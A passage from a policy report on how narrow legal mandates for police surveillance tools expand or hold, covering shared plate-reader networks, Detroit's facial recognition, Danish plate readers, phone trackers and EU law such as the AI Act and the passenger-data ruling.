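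Nearly all officers lost access by noon on the day after the San Diego City Council's vote, and the supplier disconnected its services later that week. KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* points out that the council prohibited the technology itself, so police cannot buy plate readers from another company.

### Shared plate-reader networks

That supplier was Flock Safety, whose customers can search one another's cameras. Each police agency controls its own records and decides who else may search them. An officer in an agency with wide access can enter a plate and a reason and get back sightings from thousands of places. If a city limits its own officers to serious crime, the limit doesn't bind an officer in another state who searches the same records, so the city's data can be used for whatever the most permissive agency with access allows.

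In May 2025 the technology news site 404 Media obtained license plate camera search logs from the police in Danville, Illinois. The logs listed more than 4,000 searches that local and state police around the country had run for federal agencies or with an apparent immigration focus. Some officers had typed only "immigration" or "ICE" as the reason. Many of the towns that owned the cameras had never agreed to help with immigration enforcement, and an Illinois law forbids sharing plate data for it.

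The same month, 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman, including cameras in states where abortion is legal. The officer gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". Flock and the sheriff said deputies were trying to find a missing woman whose family feared for her safety. In October 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published records showing that deputies had opened a death investigation over the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The family may still have been worried, but the search was clearly not only a welfare check.

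Other searches were personal. In San Jose, California, an off-duty officer looked up a domestic violence victim's car and told the suspect, a relative of the officer, where it was. CBS News' *San Jose police officer fired after accessing ALPR data* reports that the police chief fired the officer. The officer faced no criminal charge because the state law against misusing confidential police databases does not cover plate data. In November 2025, Georgia state investigators arrested the police chief of Braselton on charges of using plate cameras to stalk and harass people.

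The San Jose search broke the rules of the officer's own department, but the Texas deputies may not have broken any of theirs. Police in some of the cities whose cameras the deputies used would have been forbidden to run the same search.

In 2025, Flock responded to the reports by blocking searches in some states when the stated reason mentioned immigration or abortion. Because this filter relies on the stated reason, it will not stop an officer who types "investigation" instead. Flock also cut off out-of-state agencies that had searched Illinois cameras for those purposes. In August it admitted to running pilot programs with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and said it had paused them. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, conceded that the company had communicated poorly.

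Blocking direct access doesn't always keep agencies out either. In San Francisco, federal and out-of-state agencies could not search the city's Flock data directly, but a police audit found that they had been getting searches through intermediaries, according to California Insider's *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries*. The audit also found that the same queries had gone to more than 500 other networks. The police said that none of the queries mentioned immigration or reproductive care, and that the federal agencies did not include ICE or the Department of Homeland Security. That is somewhat reassuring, but the audit covered only about a year and relied on the reasons officers had entered for the searches.

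Some cities have ended their plate-reader programs or changed vendors. Austin, Texas, let its program lapse in the summer of 2025. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract with Flock that August, after a state audit found that the company had given federal agents access to Illinois data. Flock took down its cameras in Evanston and then put some back up without permission, so the city sent a cease-and-desist letter. Reno, Nevada, left Flock but immediately bought a very similar system from Axon, according to KPBS. Such a switch does not narrow the system's scope.

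San Jose kept its cameras and tightened the rules in 2026. It now deletes records after 30 days instead of a year, restricts access by federal and immigration agencies, and bars the cameras from recording vehicles at houses of worship and reproductive health clinics. The last limit is the strongest because it stops the city from collecting records that could be misused.

### Detroit

Detroit shows what can go wrong even when police stay within a narrow scope. The city bought facial recognition software in 2017, and police used it for about two years before the Board of Police Commissioners, the department's civilian oversight body, approved a policy for it in September 2019. The policy limits searches to robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and first-degree home invasion (roughly, burglary while armed or while someone is home). It prohibits live facial recognition and use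 for immigration enforcement. Officers may treat a match only as a lead, and the department must report its searches to the board every week.

In Detroit, then, the scope narrowed over time, but the new limit did not undo earlier searches. In January 2020 officers arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a store in 2018. The state police had run the facial recognition search in March 2019, six months before the board approved its policy. Shoplifting isn't on the policy's list, so the policy would have prevented the search, but detectives still had the old match and acted on it. Agaro adds that Williams had an alibi and that the police never asked about it. Their mistake became public in June 2020.

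The case of Porcha Woodruff is more troubling because a narrow mandate did not protect an innocent person. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested her for robbery and carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Detectives had searched for a face from gas station video, and the software returned an old police photograph of Woodruff, which the victim then picked from a lineup. Police held her for about 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the case a month later. The New York Times reported the case that August, after she sued. Robbery is on the list, so the search was within the board's scope.

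The lineup was not independent evidence, because it depended heavily on the facial recognition match. Facial recognition picks out people who look like the person in the video. If police then show a witness one of those people among five others who look less like the person in the video, the witness is likely to choose the person the software picked, whether or not that person was there. James Craig, then the police chief, had estimated in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police relied on it alone.

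A 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit addressed this problem by limiting what officers may do with a facial recognition match, which the list of crimes had not done. Detroit police can no longer arrest anyone based only on a match, or on a lineup that directly follows one. They must also audit the cases since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

Limiting a system to serious crimes may make each mistake more harmful, because police are more likely to arrest and jail someone they wrongly suspect of carjacking than someone they wrongly suspect of shoplifting. KPBS reports that a man in San Diego spent a month in jail after police used Flock footage to wrongly connect him to a drive-by shooting. Even the strictest definition of violent crime would have allowed police to search that footage.

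As far as the public record shows, Detroit's limit on offenses has mostly held. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the department's weekly reports showed an average of about 125 searches a year, few for a city with thousands of violent crimes. But the department writes those reports itself, as the New Orleans police did, so the board would struggle to notice a search that officers left out or filed under the wrong crime. Nearly all of the reported searches were for Black men, so the narrow scope did not spread the burden evenly.

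### Failures are easier to find than compliance

These cases don't show that most narrow mandates fail, because reporters are more likely to cover a police department that breaks its rules than one that keeps searching only for robbers. Even Detroit, where the limit seems to have held, became well known because of its wrongful arrests.

Selective reporting can make narrow mandates appear to fail far more often than they do. Suppose 100 cities adopt narrow mandates, and 20 of them later exceed the limits. Reporters uncover half of those failures and write about one of the 80 cities that complied. A reader would then know of 11 cities, 10 of which failed, so the failure rate would appear to be 91% instead of 20%.

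Known cases can also understate how often mandates are breached, because some breaches stay hidden. The alerts in New Orleans went on for about two years, and San Diego officers' plate searches became public only through the records of a misconduct case. Some cities that look compliant today may have similar undiscovered breaches.

Oversight also affects which breaches become known. San Francisco's police discovered the intermediaries' searches by auditing their own logs, and they said no other agency had discovered the problem. Hundreds of other networks had received the same queries, so a simple count of known breaches would make the department that checked look worse than those that didn't.

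To estimate how often mandates expand, researchers would need to choose a sample of cities before knowing how their programs turned out. They would record each mandate's scope on the day it took effect, then compare it with the search logs several years later, including in cities where nobody had complained. They would need to count searches as well as cities, because six internal investigations in San Diego would be a much larger share of a few hundred searches than of a million.

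## Why do narrow mandates expand?

Nobody has measured how often narrow mandates expand, but records of surveillance powers that police and other officials have held for decades show why those powers expanded. Most of the pressures come from budgets, politics and office routine, so they would apply to an automated system too.

### Reuse is cheap

Once a city has paid for a system, each further use costs little. Legal scholar Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, calls this a "cost-lowering" slippery slope. The first decision makes the second cheaper, so people who rejected the second because of its cost now support it. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about privacy or any court treating the first decision as a precedent.

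In *Slippery Slope June*, a version of the article on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh imagines a proposal to put video cameras on street lamps. The city would record over the tapes every day and not use face recognition. Some voters want no cameras, some want only this limited version, and the rest would also like face recognition and permanent archives. Volokh supposes that 30% of the voters who like cameras in principle would still vote no because of the cost.

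| Voters | Share of the public | Vote for limited cameras | Later vote for face recognition and archives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want no cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Want only limited cameras | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Want face recognition and archives too | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Total in favor | | 56% | 60% |

If the city had proposed the full system at the start, only 42% would have voted for it. Once the cameras are up, their cost no longer matters, and the full system passes with 60%. The people who wanted only limited cameras helped to bring this about, and limited cameras are the only outcome that won't last. Volokh suggests that a constitution could forbid the second step, or that the government could deliberately make it expensive, for instance by buying cameras that don't work with the software. His numbers are hypothetical, and a different mix of voters would still reject the full system.

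A narrow rule also takes work to apply, because somebody has to decide whether each case qualifies. Volokh argues in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that this burden can make a middle position hard to maintain. San Diego's police gave a similar reason for listing the forbidden uses of their license plate readers instead of the permitted ones.

### Legislatures add offenses more readily than they remove them

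In 1968, Congress limited federal wiretaps to a list of offenses. The original list included bribery, gambling and drug crimes as well as violent ones. Congress has since made it much longer, adding computer fraud in 2001, antitrust crimes such as price fixing in 2006, and theft of medical products in 2012. When Congress extended the law to electronic communications such as email in 1986, it let prosecutors seek orders to intercept them in investigations of any federal felony.

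A legislator can argue for adding an offense by pointing to its victims, but to remove one she has to explain why police should give up a tool against, for example, people who steal cancer drugs, and few voters will thank her for it. Each addition is also small compared with the existing list, so opponents have little reason to fight it.

In U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, drugs were the most serious offense under investigation in 51% of wiretap applications, while homicide and assault together made up about 6%.

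But a longer list has not led to more wiretaps in recent years. Judges authorized 4,148 in 2015 and 1,735 in 2025, a fall of 58%. Almost all of the decline was in cases where drugs were the most serious offense, which fell from 3,292 to 887. The total for all other cases went from 856 to 848.

Cost is probably one reason wiretaps haven't spread. The average wiretap in 2025 ran for 47 days and cost about $93,000, and investigators failed to read the messages in more than 90% of the taps where they encountered encryption. The hundredth tap costs roughly as much as the first, so Volokh's mechanism barely applies. A plate-reader search costs almost nothing once the cameras are up, and an automated system for violent crime would be much closer in cost to the plate reader than to the wiretap. A city therefore can't assume that a long list would do as little harm with such a system as it has with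 wiretaps.

### Danish plate readers

Denmark introduced plate readers to fight organized crime. *Denmark about to implement a nationwide ANPR system* (2014), by the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), reports that the money came from a political agreement on cross-border crime and that organized burglary was a particular focus. But the rules were broader from the start, because the first order, *Bekendtgørelse om politiets anvendelse af automatisk nummerpladegenkendelse (ANPG)* (copy from Folketinget, the Danish parliament), already let police put a car on their hotlist if it was uninsured or had missed an inspection.

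The Justice Ministry issued the rules as an administrative order, so parliament never voted on them. The ministry later issued a new order in 2017 (*Bekendtgørelse om politiets anvendelse af automatisk nummerpladegenkendelse (ANPG)*) and an amendment in 2022 (*Bekendtgørelse om ændring af bekendtgørelse om politiets anvendelse af automatisk nummerpladegenkendelse (ANPG)*), both available in Retsinformation, the official legal database.

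| | 2016 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotlist categories | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| Some of the additions | | Haulage firms suspected of tampering with emissions equipment; people wanted for court or prison | Firms suspected of not paying road charges; people suspected of breaking rules on transporting animals |
| How long police keep plates from fixed cameras that match nothing on the hotlist | At most 30 days, and only in a targeted operation | At most 30 days, and only in a targeted operation | 60 days, if the camera supports a police priority |

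The ministry removed no category in either revision. The 2017 order also let police use the data to plan immigration checks.

The last row of the table concerns Denmark, whose data protection agency had concluded in 2015 that keeping every plate would be illegal. The first order therefore let police keep non-matching plates only during operations limited in time and area. According to EDRi's *Denmark*, the police decided in November 2016 that all 24 fixed camera sites were part of targeted operations until the end of 2017. They then stored 830,000 non-matching plates a day, about 90 for every match.

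Freedom of information requests revealed this in the summer of 2017. The police replied that the area was limited because not every road had a camera, and the time was limited because the operation had an end date, which they could extend. On that reading, the rule would allow almost anything. EDRi campaigns against such systems, but the police confirmed the practice. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Høringssvar over udkast til bekendtgørelse om ændring af bekendtgørelse om politiets anvendelse* cites an official 2018 figure of more than 21 million such plates in a month. In 2022, about five years after the police had changed the practice, the ministry amended the rule to fit it by dropping the targeted-operation test for fixed cameras.

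The network also grew. In the Danish Ministry of Justice's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 192 (Alm. del) fra Folketingets Transportudvalg* (2021), a reply to a parliamentary committee, the minister described plans to go from 48 to 160 fixed sites and from 66 to 171 mobile readers, and said the ministry had scheduled no regular evaluations of the order. The ministry's later *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 1342 (Alm. del) fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2025) reports that by September 2025 police had about 210 mobile readers and had opened 104 of the 112 new fixed sites. A member of parliament had asked for readers in every police vehicle. The police answered that their IT projects were too far behind for them to take on another large one, an obstacle that more money and staff would remove.

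### Crises and blame

A crisis makes it harder to oppose new powers. Bloss (2007), in *Escalating U.S. Police Surveillance after 9/11*, argues that American lawmakers and courts have repeatedly relaxed privacy protections in response to perceived threats. His main example is the Patriot Act, which became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks and changed fifteen federal laws. Before the act, the government could use special foreign intelligence powers only if gathering such intelligence was the purpose of the search. Afterwards, intelligence gathering only had to be a "significant" purpose, so the main aim could be an ordinary prosecution.

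The act also let police search a home and tell the owner later. Congress passed the act in response to terrorism but did not limit this power to terrorism cases. In 2013, by the Electronic Frontier Foundation's count, only 51 of 11,129 requests to use it concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs.

Bloss notes that police had been asking for more surveillance powers before 2001. A crisis often helps existing proposals pass, and the new powers usually outlast it. Violent crime can have a similar effect on a smaller scale, as when New Orleans lifted most of its ban on facial recognition while killings were rising.

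Fear of blame also expands mandates between crises. Suppose a police chief deletes license plate records after a week, and a killer's car passed a camera nine days ago. The victim's family can point to the missing record and blame the chief who chose the deadline. If she keeps the records for a year instead, thousands of drivers lose some privacy, but most will never know that anyone looked them up. A chief who wants to keep her job therefore has a reason to prefer the longer period, even if she thinks a week is enough.

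Public inquiries can strengthen this lesson. The 9/11 Commission faulted the CIA and the FBI for failing to share what they knew about two of the hijackers. Officials also sometimes face an inquiry for watching too much. In 1975 and 1976, the Senate's Church Committee investigated decades of domestic spying, but by then many of the officials responsible had retired or died. This account of why mandates expand is more an argument than a finding, because officials seldom record that they widened a search to avoid blame.

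### Phone trackers

A cell-site simulator imitates a cell tower. Nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identifying numbers, which lets police locate a particular phone. Manufacturers first designed the devices for the military, and officials presented them to the public as a way to catch terrorists and kidnappers.

USA Today reporter Brad Heath found in *Police secretly track cellphones to solve routine crimes* (2015) that Baltimore police had used a cellphone-tracking device to find a man who had smashed a car window and taken a cellphone, and to look for a car thief and a woman who made harassing calls. A detective testified that officers had used such devices more than 4,300 times since 2007, or more than once a day.

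Some of these searches were for serious crimes. Baltimore has a great deal of serious violence, and Vice mentions homicides and shootings among the cases. CNS Maryland reports that police in the state also used the trackers to investigate robberies of pizza deliverymen, which may sound trivial but count as violent crimes in the FBI's statistics. But stealing a phone from a parked car is not a violent crime under any of the usual definitions.

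Grants helped police buy the trackers. The House Oversight Committee's *Law Enforcement Use of Cell-Site Simulation Technologies* (2016), a congressional staff report, puts the price of a device between $41,500 and $500,000. The Department of Homeland Security let state and local police buy them with preparedness grants, including some from a program for preventing terrorism. Homeland Security identified $1.8 million in such purchases but did not track them separately, so the total may be higher. The grant covers some or all of a police department's cost, and the department probably has very few terrorists to look for, so the device will sit unused unless officers find other uses for it. The committee did not trace which grant-funded trackers police used for minor crimes, so this part of the explanation is plausible but unproven.

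Vendors also have an interest in wider use. Genetec, which supplied Denmark's plate readers, reports in *ANPR has met the Police’s expectations* that the results were so good that the police intend to add cameras. A supplier has no similar reason to publicize a customer who decided that the existing cameras were enough. *Police surveillance is not just for emergencies, no matter what they say* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, claims that police in the United States sometimes answer worried residents from vendor scripts. It adds that agencies now use plate readers to check whether schoolchildren live in the right district and to investigate noisy mufflers. Wider targets can also make a product look more accurate.

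For years, secrecy kept anyone from correcting how police used phone trackers. Police who wanted a tracker had to sign an agreement with the FBI not to disclose the device, even in a prosecution that depended on it. Some agreements also required local prosecutors to drop a case if the FBI did not approve disclosure. Defense lawyers couldn't challenge searches they didn't know about, so judges had few chances to rule on them.

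Change came quickly after the press exposed the practice. The House committee opened its inquiry in April 2015. Five months later, with a public hearing approaching, the Justice Department began requiring a warrant in most situations, and Homeland Security soon did the same. In Baltimore, public defenders started reviewing old convictions and planned to ask the court to throw out "a large number" of them, according to The Washington Times (2015). The secrecy had therefore also put some guilty people's convictions at risk.

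The new federal policies raised the standard of proof for federal agents, but they did not make the mandate narrow again, because a judge can still issue a warrant to find a stolen phone. The policies also did not bind state and local police, many of whom kept using court orders with a lower standard.

### British councils

In Britain, loose wording was enough to let a surveillance mandate expand. A 2009 survey found that local councils were using covert surveillance against littering, illegal dumping and dog fouling. They relied on the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which critics called an anti-terror law. *Technology and “Mission Creep”*, a University of Bristol teaching page, describes the Act as intended for serious crime and terrorism and says officials had "stretched" it.

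The councils hadn't needed to stretch the act much. It let them authorize surveillance to prevent or detect crime or to prevent disorder, with no minimum level of seriousness, and a council's own officials could give the approval. In 2008 it emerged that Poole council had secretly watched a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school. A tribunal ruled the surveillance unlawful, but only after the family complained.

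Parliament narrowed the power in 2012. A council now needs a magistrate's approval for this kind of covert surveillance, and the offense must carry a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, unless it is selling alcohol or tobacco to children. The threshold rules out surveillance for littering and dog fouling, which lead only to fines, but still allows it for illegal dumping, which can carry up to five years in prison.

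Councils used the power much less afterwards. Its use had already been falling, probably because of the bad publicity, so the new rules can't explain all of the decline. A council can also still watch people without an authorization under the act, though it is then more likely to lose if someone sues.

### Limits that held or came back

Singapore's government promised in 2020 to use data from TraceTogether, its Covid contact-tracing program, only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that police could demand the data under the ordinary law on criminal investigations, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law within about a month that let police use the data only for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, and made unauthorized use a criminal offense. The new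 law allowed police more than the original promise had, but much less than the ordinary law had. The government wound down the program in 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except for records in the murder case.

Germany charges trucks to use its highways, and the toll system records where they go. In 2003 a local court ordered the release of toll data to help police find a stolen truck, even though the toll law reserved the data for collecting tolls. Parliament responded by adding an explicit ban on handing over, using or seizing the data under any other law.

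A much harder case tested the ban a few years later. From 2008, a truck driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German highways and seriously wounded a woman. Police could not use the toll records, so they set up their own plate readers along the stretches where he was shooting and caught him in 2013. The head of the federal police agency then called for access to toll data in serious cases, but parliament did not lift the ban. Police might have found the man sooner with the toll records.

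The rules for the Danish hotlist did prevent one extension. A member of parliament asked whether plate readers at the border could help collect unpaid parking fines from foreign drivers. The police said no because the order lists every permitted category and parking fines are not among them, according to the Danish Ministry of Justice's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 374 (Alm. del) fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2023).

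Within a single Danish order, the list of categories continued to constrain the police, but the targeted-operation test did not. The list leaves little to interpret because a category is either on it or not. The test required the operation to be limited in time and area but did not specify the limits, so the police decided them.

Specific wording was not enough in the toll case, because police could use a broader power in another law. Singapore's promise failed for a similar reason. The German ban is stronger because it expressly overrides other laws. A drafter who writes "police may use this data only for the following crimes" should therefore add that general powers to demand evidence do not create an exception.

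How easily a mandate expands also depends on who can change its text. In Germany and Singapore only parliament could widen the limit, after a debate that opponents could follow. In Denmark a minister can add parking fines to the hotlist by signing an amendment.

The need for public cooperation probably helped in Singapore. Contact tracing worked only if people carried the app or a token, so the government had a practical reason to win back their trust. Drivers can't opt out of plate readers in the same way. Singapore is therefore an encouraging example, but a city can't easily copy it for street cameras.

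The surest way to keep a mandate narrow is to limit what the system collects. Pereira and Raetzsch (2022), in *From banal surveillance to function creep*, compared three uses of plate readers in Denmark. The police collected more and more data with little public oversight. Low-emission zones used much the same technology, but regulators and designers had set up the cameras in a way that avoided mass collection.

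These examples are few, and they are well known partly because the limits held. They suggest what a drafter should try, but they can't show how often it works.

### When expansion is a legitimate choice

Defenders of expansion have a reasonable argument. In Volokh's example, 60% of voters wanted face recognition all along, and only the cost stopped them. If a city learns that its cameras could find kidnapped children, its council should be free to allow that use. An unchangeable mandate would let one year's voters overrule all later ones. Danish politicians announced their camera expansion in 2019 and put it in the 2020 budget, so that step looks like ordinary politics.

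This objection is right about decisions made openly, and Koops's definition of function creep allows for them. It is weaker where the burden falls mainly on a minority, because the majority can vote for searches that its own members will rarely undergo. It also can't justify a change that no voter or legislator knew about.

Broken promises hurt supporters of policing too. In Volokh's example, the limited cameras pass with 56% of the vote, including 14 points from people who oppose face recognition. If those people expect the city to add it later, they will vote no, and the cameras will fail with 42%. A government that lets narrow programs expand may no longer be able to get narrow programs approved. Something like this happened in San Diego, where the council ended the plate-reader program.

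One can distinguish an open decision to expand a mandate from drift by checking whether the decision came before the new use, whether someone other than the system's users made it, and whether the public could have anticipated it.

| Change | Decision before the new use? | Made by someone other than the users? | Public in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore police use phone trackers for minor thefts | No known decision | No | No |
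| Danish police declare every fixed camera site "targeted" (2016) | Yes, within the police | No | No |
| Denmark allows 60 days' storage without a targeted operation (2022) | Partly, since police already stored the plates for 30 days | Yes, the ministry | Yes, through a consultation |
| Singapore allows police to use contact-tracing data for listed crimes (2021) | No, police had already used it once | Yes, parliament | Yes |
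| Congress adds antitrust crimes to the wiretap list (2006) | Yes | Yes | Yes, though within a much larger bill |

Baltimore's phone trackers and the Danish police decision of 2016 are clear cases of drift. The antitrust amendment was an open decision. The decisions by Singapore's parliament and the Danish ministry are mixed cases. Singapore's parliament had a real choice, because it could have banned police use. The Danish ministry was mostly approving what police already did, and by then refusing would have taken away a tool that detectives relied on every day.

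The decision should also state what changes on each of the five dimensions. A council that votes to "extend the camera program" may think it is buying more cameras, while the police think it has approved using the cameras for more offenses. A vote to keep all plate records for 60 days instead of 30 is much harder to misunderstand.

A city can check its own records to see whether a new use began before it was approved. If the audit log shows the first search for a new kind of offense in March, and the council approved searches for that offense in June, the program operated outside its mandate for three months. The council may still decide that such a use is a good one, but police should stop it until the vote so that the council isn't deciding about a practice that has already become routine.

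## How do existing laws tie police systems to serious crime?

European and American laws regulate particular police tools and seldom give a police system a single aim, such as preventing violent crime. Each law uses a different kind of limit. Some list offenses, German constitutional law often requires a definite threat to someone's life or safety, and a French law lists things that a camera may be used to detect, such as an abandoned bag.

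### Reusing data for another crime

The European Union's Law Enforcement Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), sets out what each member country's data protection law for police must contain. Article 4, which covers purpose limitation, requires police to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it for incompatible ones. If police gathered license plate records to find a kidnapper, the rule seems to bar them from using those records in a shoplifting case.

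The same article then permits much of that reuse. Police may process the data for a different purpose if the law authorizes it and the processing is necessary and proportionate to the new purpose. That purpose has to be a police one, such as preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, but the crime can be minor. A detective with a shoplifting case therefore needs a law that lets him search the plate records and an argument that the search is proportionate to a theft. He might well lose that argument if somebody challenges the search, but otherwise it won't be tested.

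The European Union's *Article 9 Specific processing conditions* also allows uses outside policing only if a law authorizes them. A school district that wanted the plate records to check where pupils live would need a law allowing it.

An exception for other police purposes makes sense when an officer investigating a burglary finds evidence of a murder. But the directive applies the same test when police use data from a murder investigation to investigate a burglary, so proportionality is the only limit on that reuse.

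German constitutional law is stricter. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), a summary of a ruling on police software, explains a test called hypothetical recollection. Roughly, police may use data for a new purpose only if they could lawfully collect it again for that purpose. If they collected it to solve a kidnapping, they may use it for a comparably serious crime or a danger to comparably important interests, but not for shoplifting. A city could write a similar rule into a mandate by forbidding the reuse of data for any offense that would not have justified collecting it.

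### Live facial recognition in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification (mostly live facial recognition) in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three aims. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's copy of the provision, gives the aims as follows:

- Searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
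- Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
- Finding or identifying a suspect in a listed offense that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The list in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 2 List of criminal offences referred to in Article 5(1)* has 16 entries, including murder, grievous bodily injury, rape, kidnapping and "organised or armed robbery", but also drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage. The drafters started from the 32 offenses in the EU's law on arrest warrants and kept those for which they thought live identification could be necessary.

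A suspect's offense must be on the list and also carry the four-year maximum, so a country can't bring burglary within the rule by raising the sentence. None of the six incidents on which the earlier drafts of "violent crime" differed would clearly permit a live search for the suspect. The purse snatcher, for example, would qualify only if he was armed or part of a gang. Police might still be able to search for the man who texted a death threat under the second aim if the danger was imminent. The list excludes a lot of minor violence, but it doesn't limit the tool to violent crime, since a factory owner who poisoned a river could qualify as a suspect.

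A country must pass its own law to allow any of these uses, and it can choose to allow only some of them. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. The court or authority can approve a use only if the period, the area and the people sought are limited to what is strictly necessary. In an emergency, police can begin at once but must request approval within 24 hours, compared with 48 hours under American wiretap law. If approval is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the results.

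Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and no decision with adverse legal effects may be based on its output alone. A permanent network that checks everyone against a watchlist, like the one in New Orleans, would almost certainly fail these conditions.

The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage. The AI Act classifies these searches as high-risk and requires a link to a specific offense, threat or missing person, but the offense need not be serious. Police will have to ask a court or another authority for approval within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offense. Police could therefore use a recording to find a shoplifter the next day, even though they may not use live facial recognition to look for that person.

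The rules on recorded footage have also been delayed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most duties for high-risk systems in biometrics and law enforcement now start on December 2, 2027, instead of in August 2026. The amendment also banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an information site's summary of the amendment, lists no changes to the limits on live identification, which have applied since February 2025.

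### Predicting offenses from a profile

The AI Act also forbids using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. It exempts AI that helps a human assess someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. If a camera recorded a man running from a stabbing, software could help a detective compare him with other suspects, because the investigation starts from a fact about that stabbing. It would be illegal to use software to search a city's records for young men who had lost their jobs and predict which of them would stab someone.

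The ban has no exception for serious crime, so predicting a murder from a profile alone is as illegal as predicting a theft. This makes sense if the objection is to treating someone as a suspect because of his personal traits.

The word "solely" is difficult to apply because the provision doesn't specify how much evidence besides profiling is enough, so a court would have to decide. A vendor might add an old arrest to a score based on age, address and debts, then claim that the score no longer depends only on profiling. This argument is weak because the arrest concerns an old offense and the software is using it to guess about a new one.

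The ban also applies only to predictions of the risk that a person will offend, so it does not cover maps of likely crime locations or, on its wording, software that predicts victims. If a European police force used a list of likely victims to look for shooters, as Chicago's officers did, it could expect a dispute over whether the ban depends on the system's design or its use. The force should probably lose, because the provision covers the use of a system as well as its sale.

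### Passenger data and ordinary crime

A Belgian human rights group challenged the Belgian law implementing the EU directive on screening airline passenger records, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether the directive was valid. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld the directive, but only by interpreting several of its provisions much more narrowly than their wording suggests.

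| | The directive's wording | The court's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | Terrorism, and listed offenses with a maximum sentence of at least three years | The offense must also be serious in practice and have at least an indirect link with air travel |
| Flights within the EU | A country may include all of them | All of them only during a genuine terrorist threat and for a limited time; otherwise selected routes, travel patterns or airports |
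| Databases for comparison | "Relevant databases" | Only databases of people or objects that police are seeking or have under alert |
| Storage | Five years for everyone | Six months for everyone; longer only with objective evidence of a risk |

The court reasoned that fighting crime in general can justify a minor intrusion, but only fighting serious crime can justify a serious one. The screening is a serious intrusion, so police may not use it against ordinary crime. The judges recognized that maximum sentences can't fully separate serious crime from ordinary crime. In Germany, for example, cheating a landlord out of 200 euros meets both of the directive's written conditions, because fraud is on its list and carries up to five years in prison. The court requires each country to exclude such cases from the screening.

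It did not define ordinary crime, though, so national authorities have to draw the line. A programmer can encode a list and a number of years, but a person has to look at the case to judge whether a crime is "serious in practice". The link with air travel also depends on the facts. If a man kills his wife at home and stays in town, the crime has no such link, but it does if he flies abroad to escape arrest.

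The ruling changed little about who is screened on flights in and out of the EU. The judges accepted that police must screen every passenger, because an attacker could get around the checks if whole groups were exempt. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected the software's matches for at least five out of six people it flagged. The court therefore held that the system's suitability depends largely on this human review. A national unit must review each match using objective criteria before passing it to other authorities.

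Police also can't use the records for another task. EU law rules out using such a system within the EU to improve border controls or combat illegal immigration, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). So a country can't require the records to fight terrorism and then use them to look for people without visas.

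Reinterpreting the directive avoided a gap in the law, but an official who reads only the directive will still find the five-year period. National lawmakers and police have to put the narrower rules into practice, and someone may have to sue if they don't.

### Software that changes its own criteria

The directive lets the national units check passengers against "pre-determined" criteria, for example a combination of travel habits common among smugglers. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. If the software could change its own criteria, the person reviewing a match might be unable to tell why the passenger was flagged, and the passenger could not challenge the reason in court.

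The ban on systems that modify themselves would not obviously apply to software that learns from past cases but stops changing before police use it, especially if people had reviewed each version. But such software can be just as hard to understand as a system that keeps changing, so it might fail the court's other requirement, that a passenger be able to understand how the criteria and the program work. A list of ten written rules would be much safer legally, even if it caught fewer smugglers.

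The German Federal Constitutional Court (2023) was more permissive, allowing police to use self-learning systems if special procedural safeguards make up for the difficulty of checking them. It also pointed out that rigidly programmed software can be too complex for its users to follow, so banning self-learning would not by itself guarantee that people can check a system.

### Germany's sliding scale

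The German case concerned laws in two states, Hesse and Hamburg, that let police link separate databases and search them together. Hesse's police used their platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year, while Hamburg's police had not yet used their power. Both laws allowed automated analysis to prevent offenses on German law's list of crimes that can justify a wiretap.

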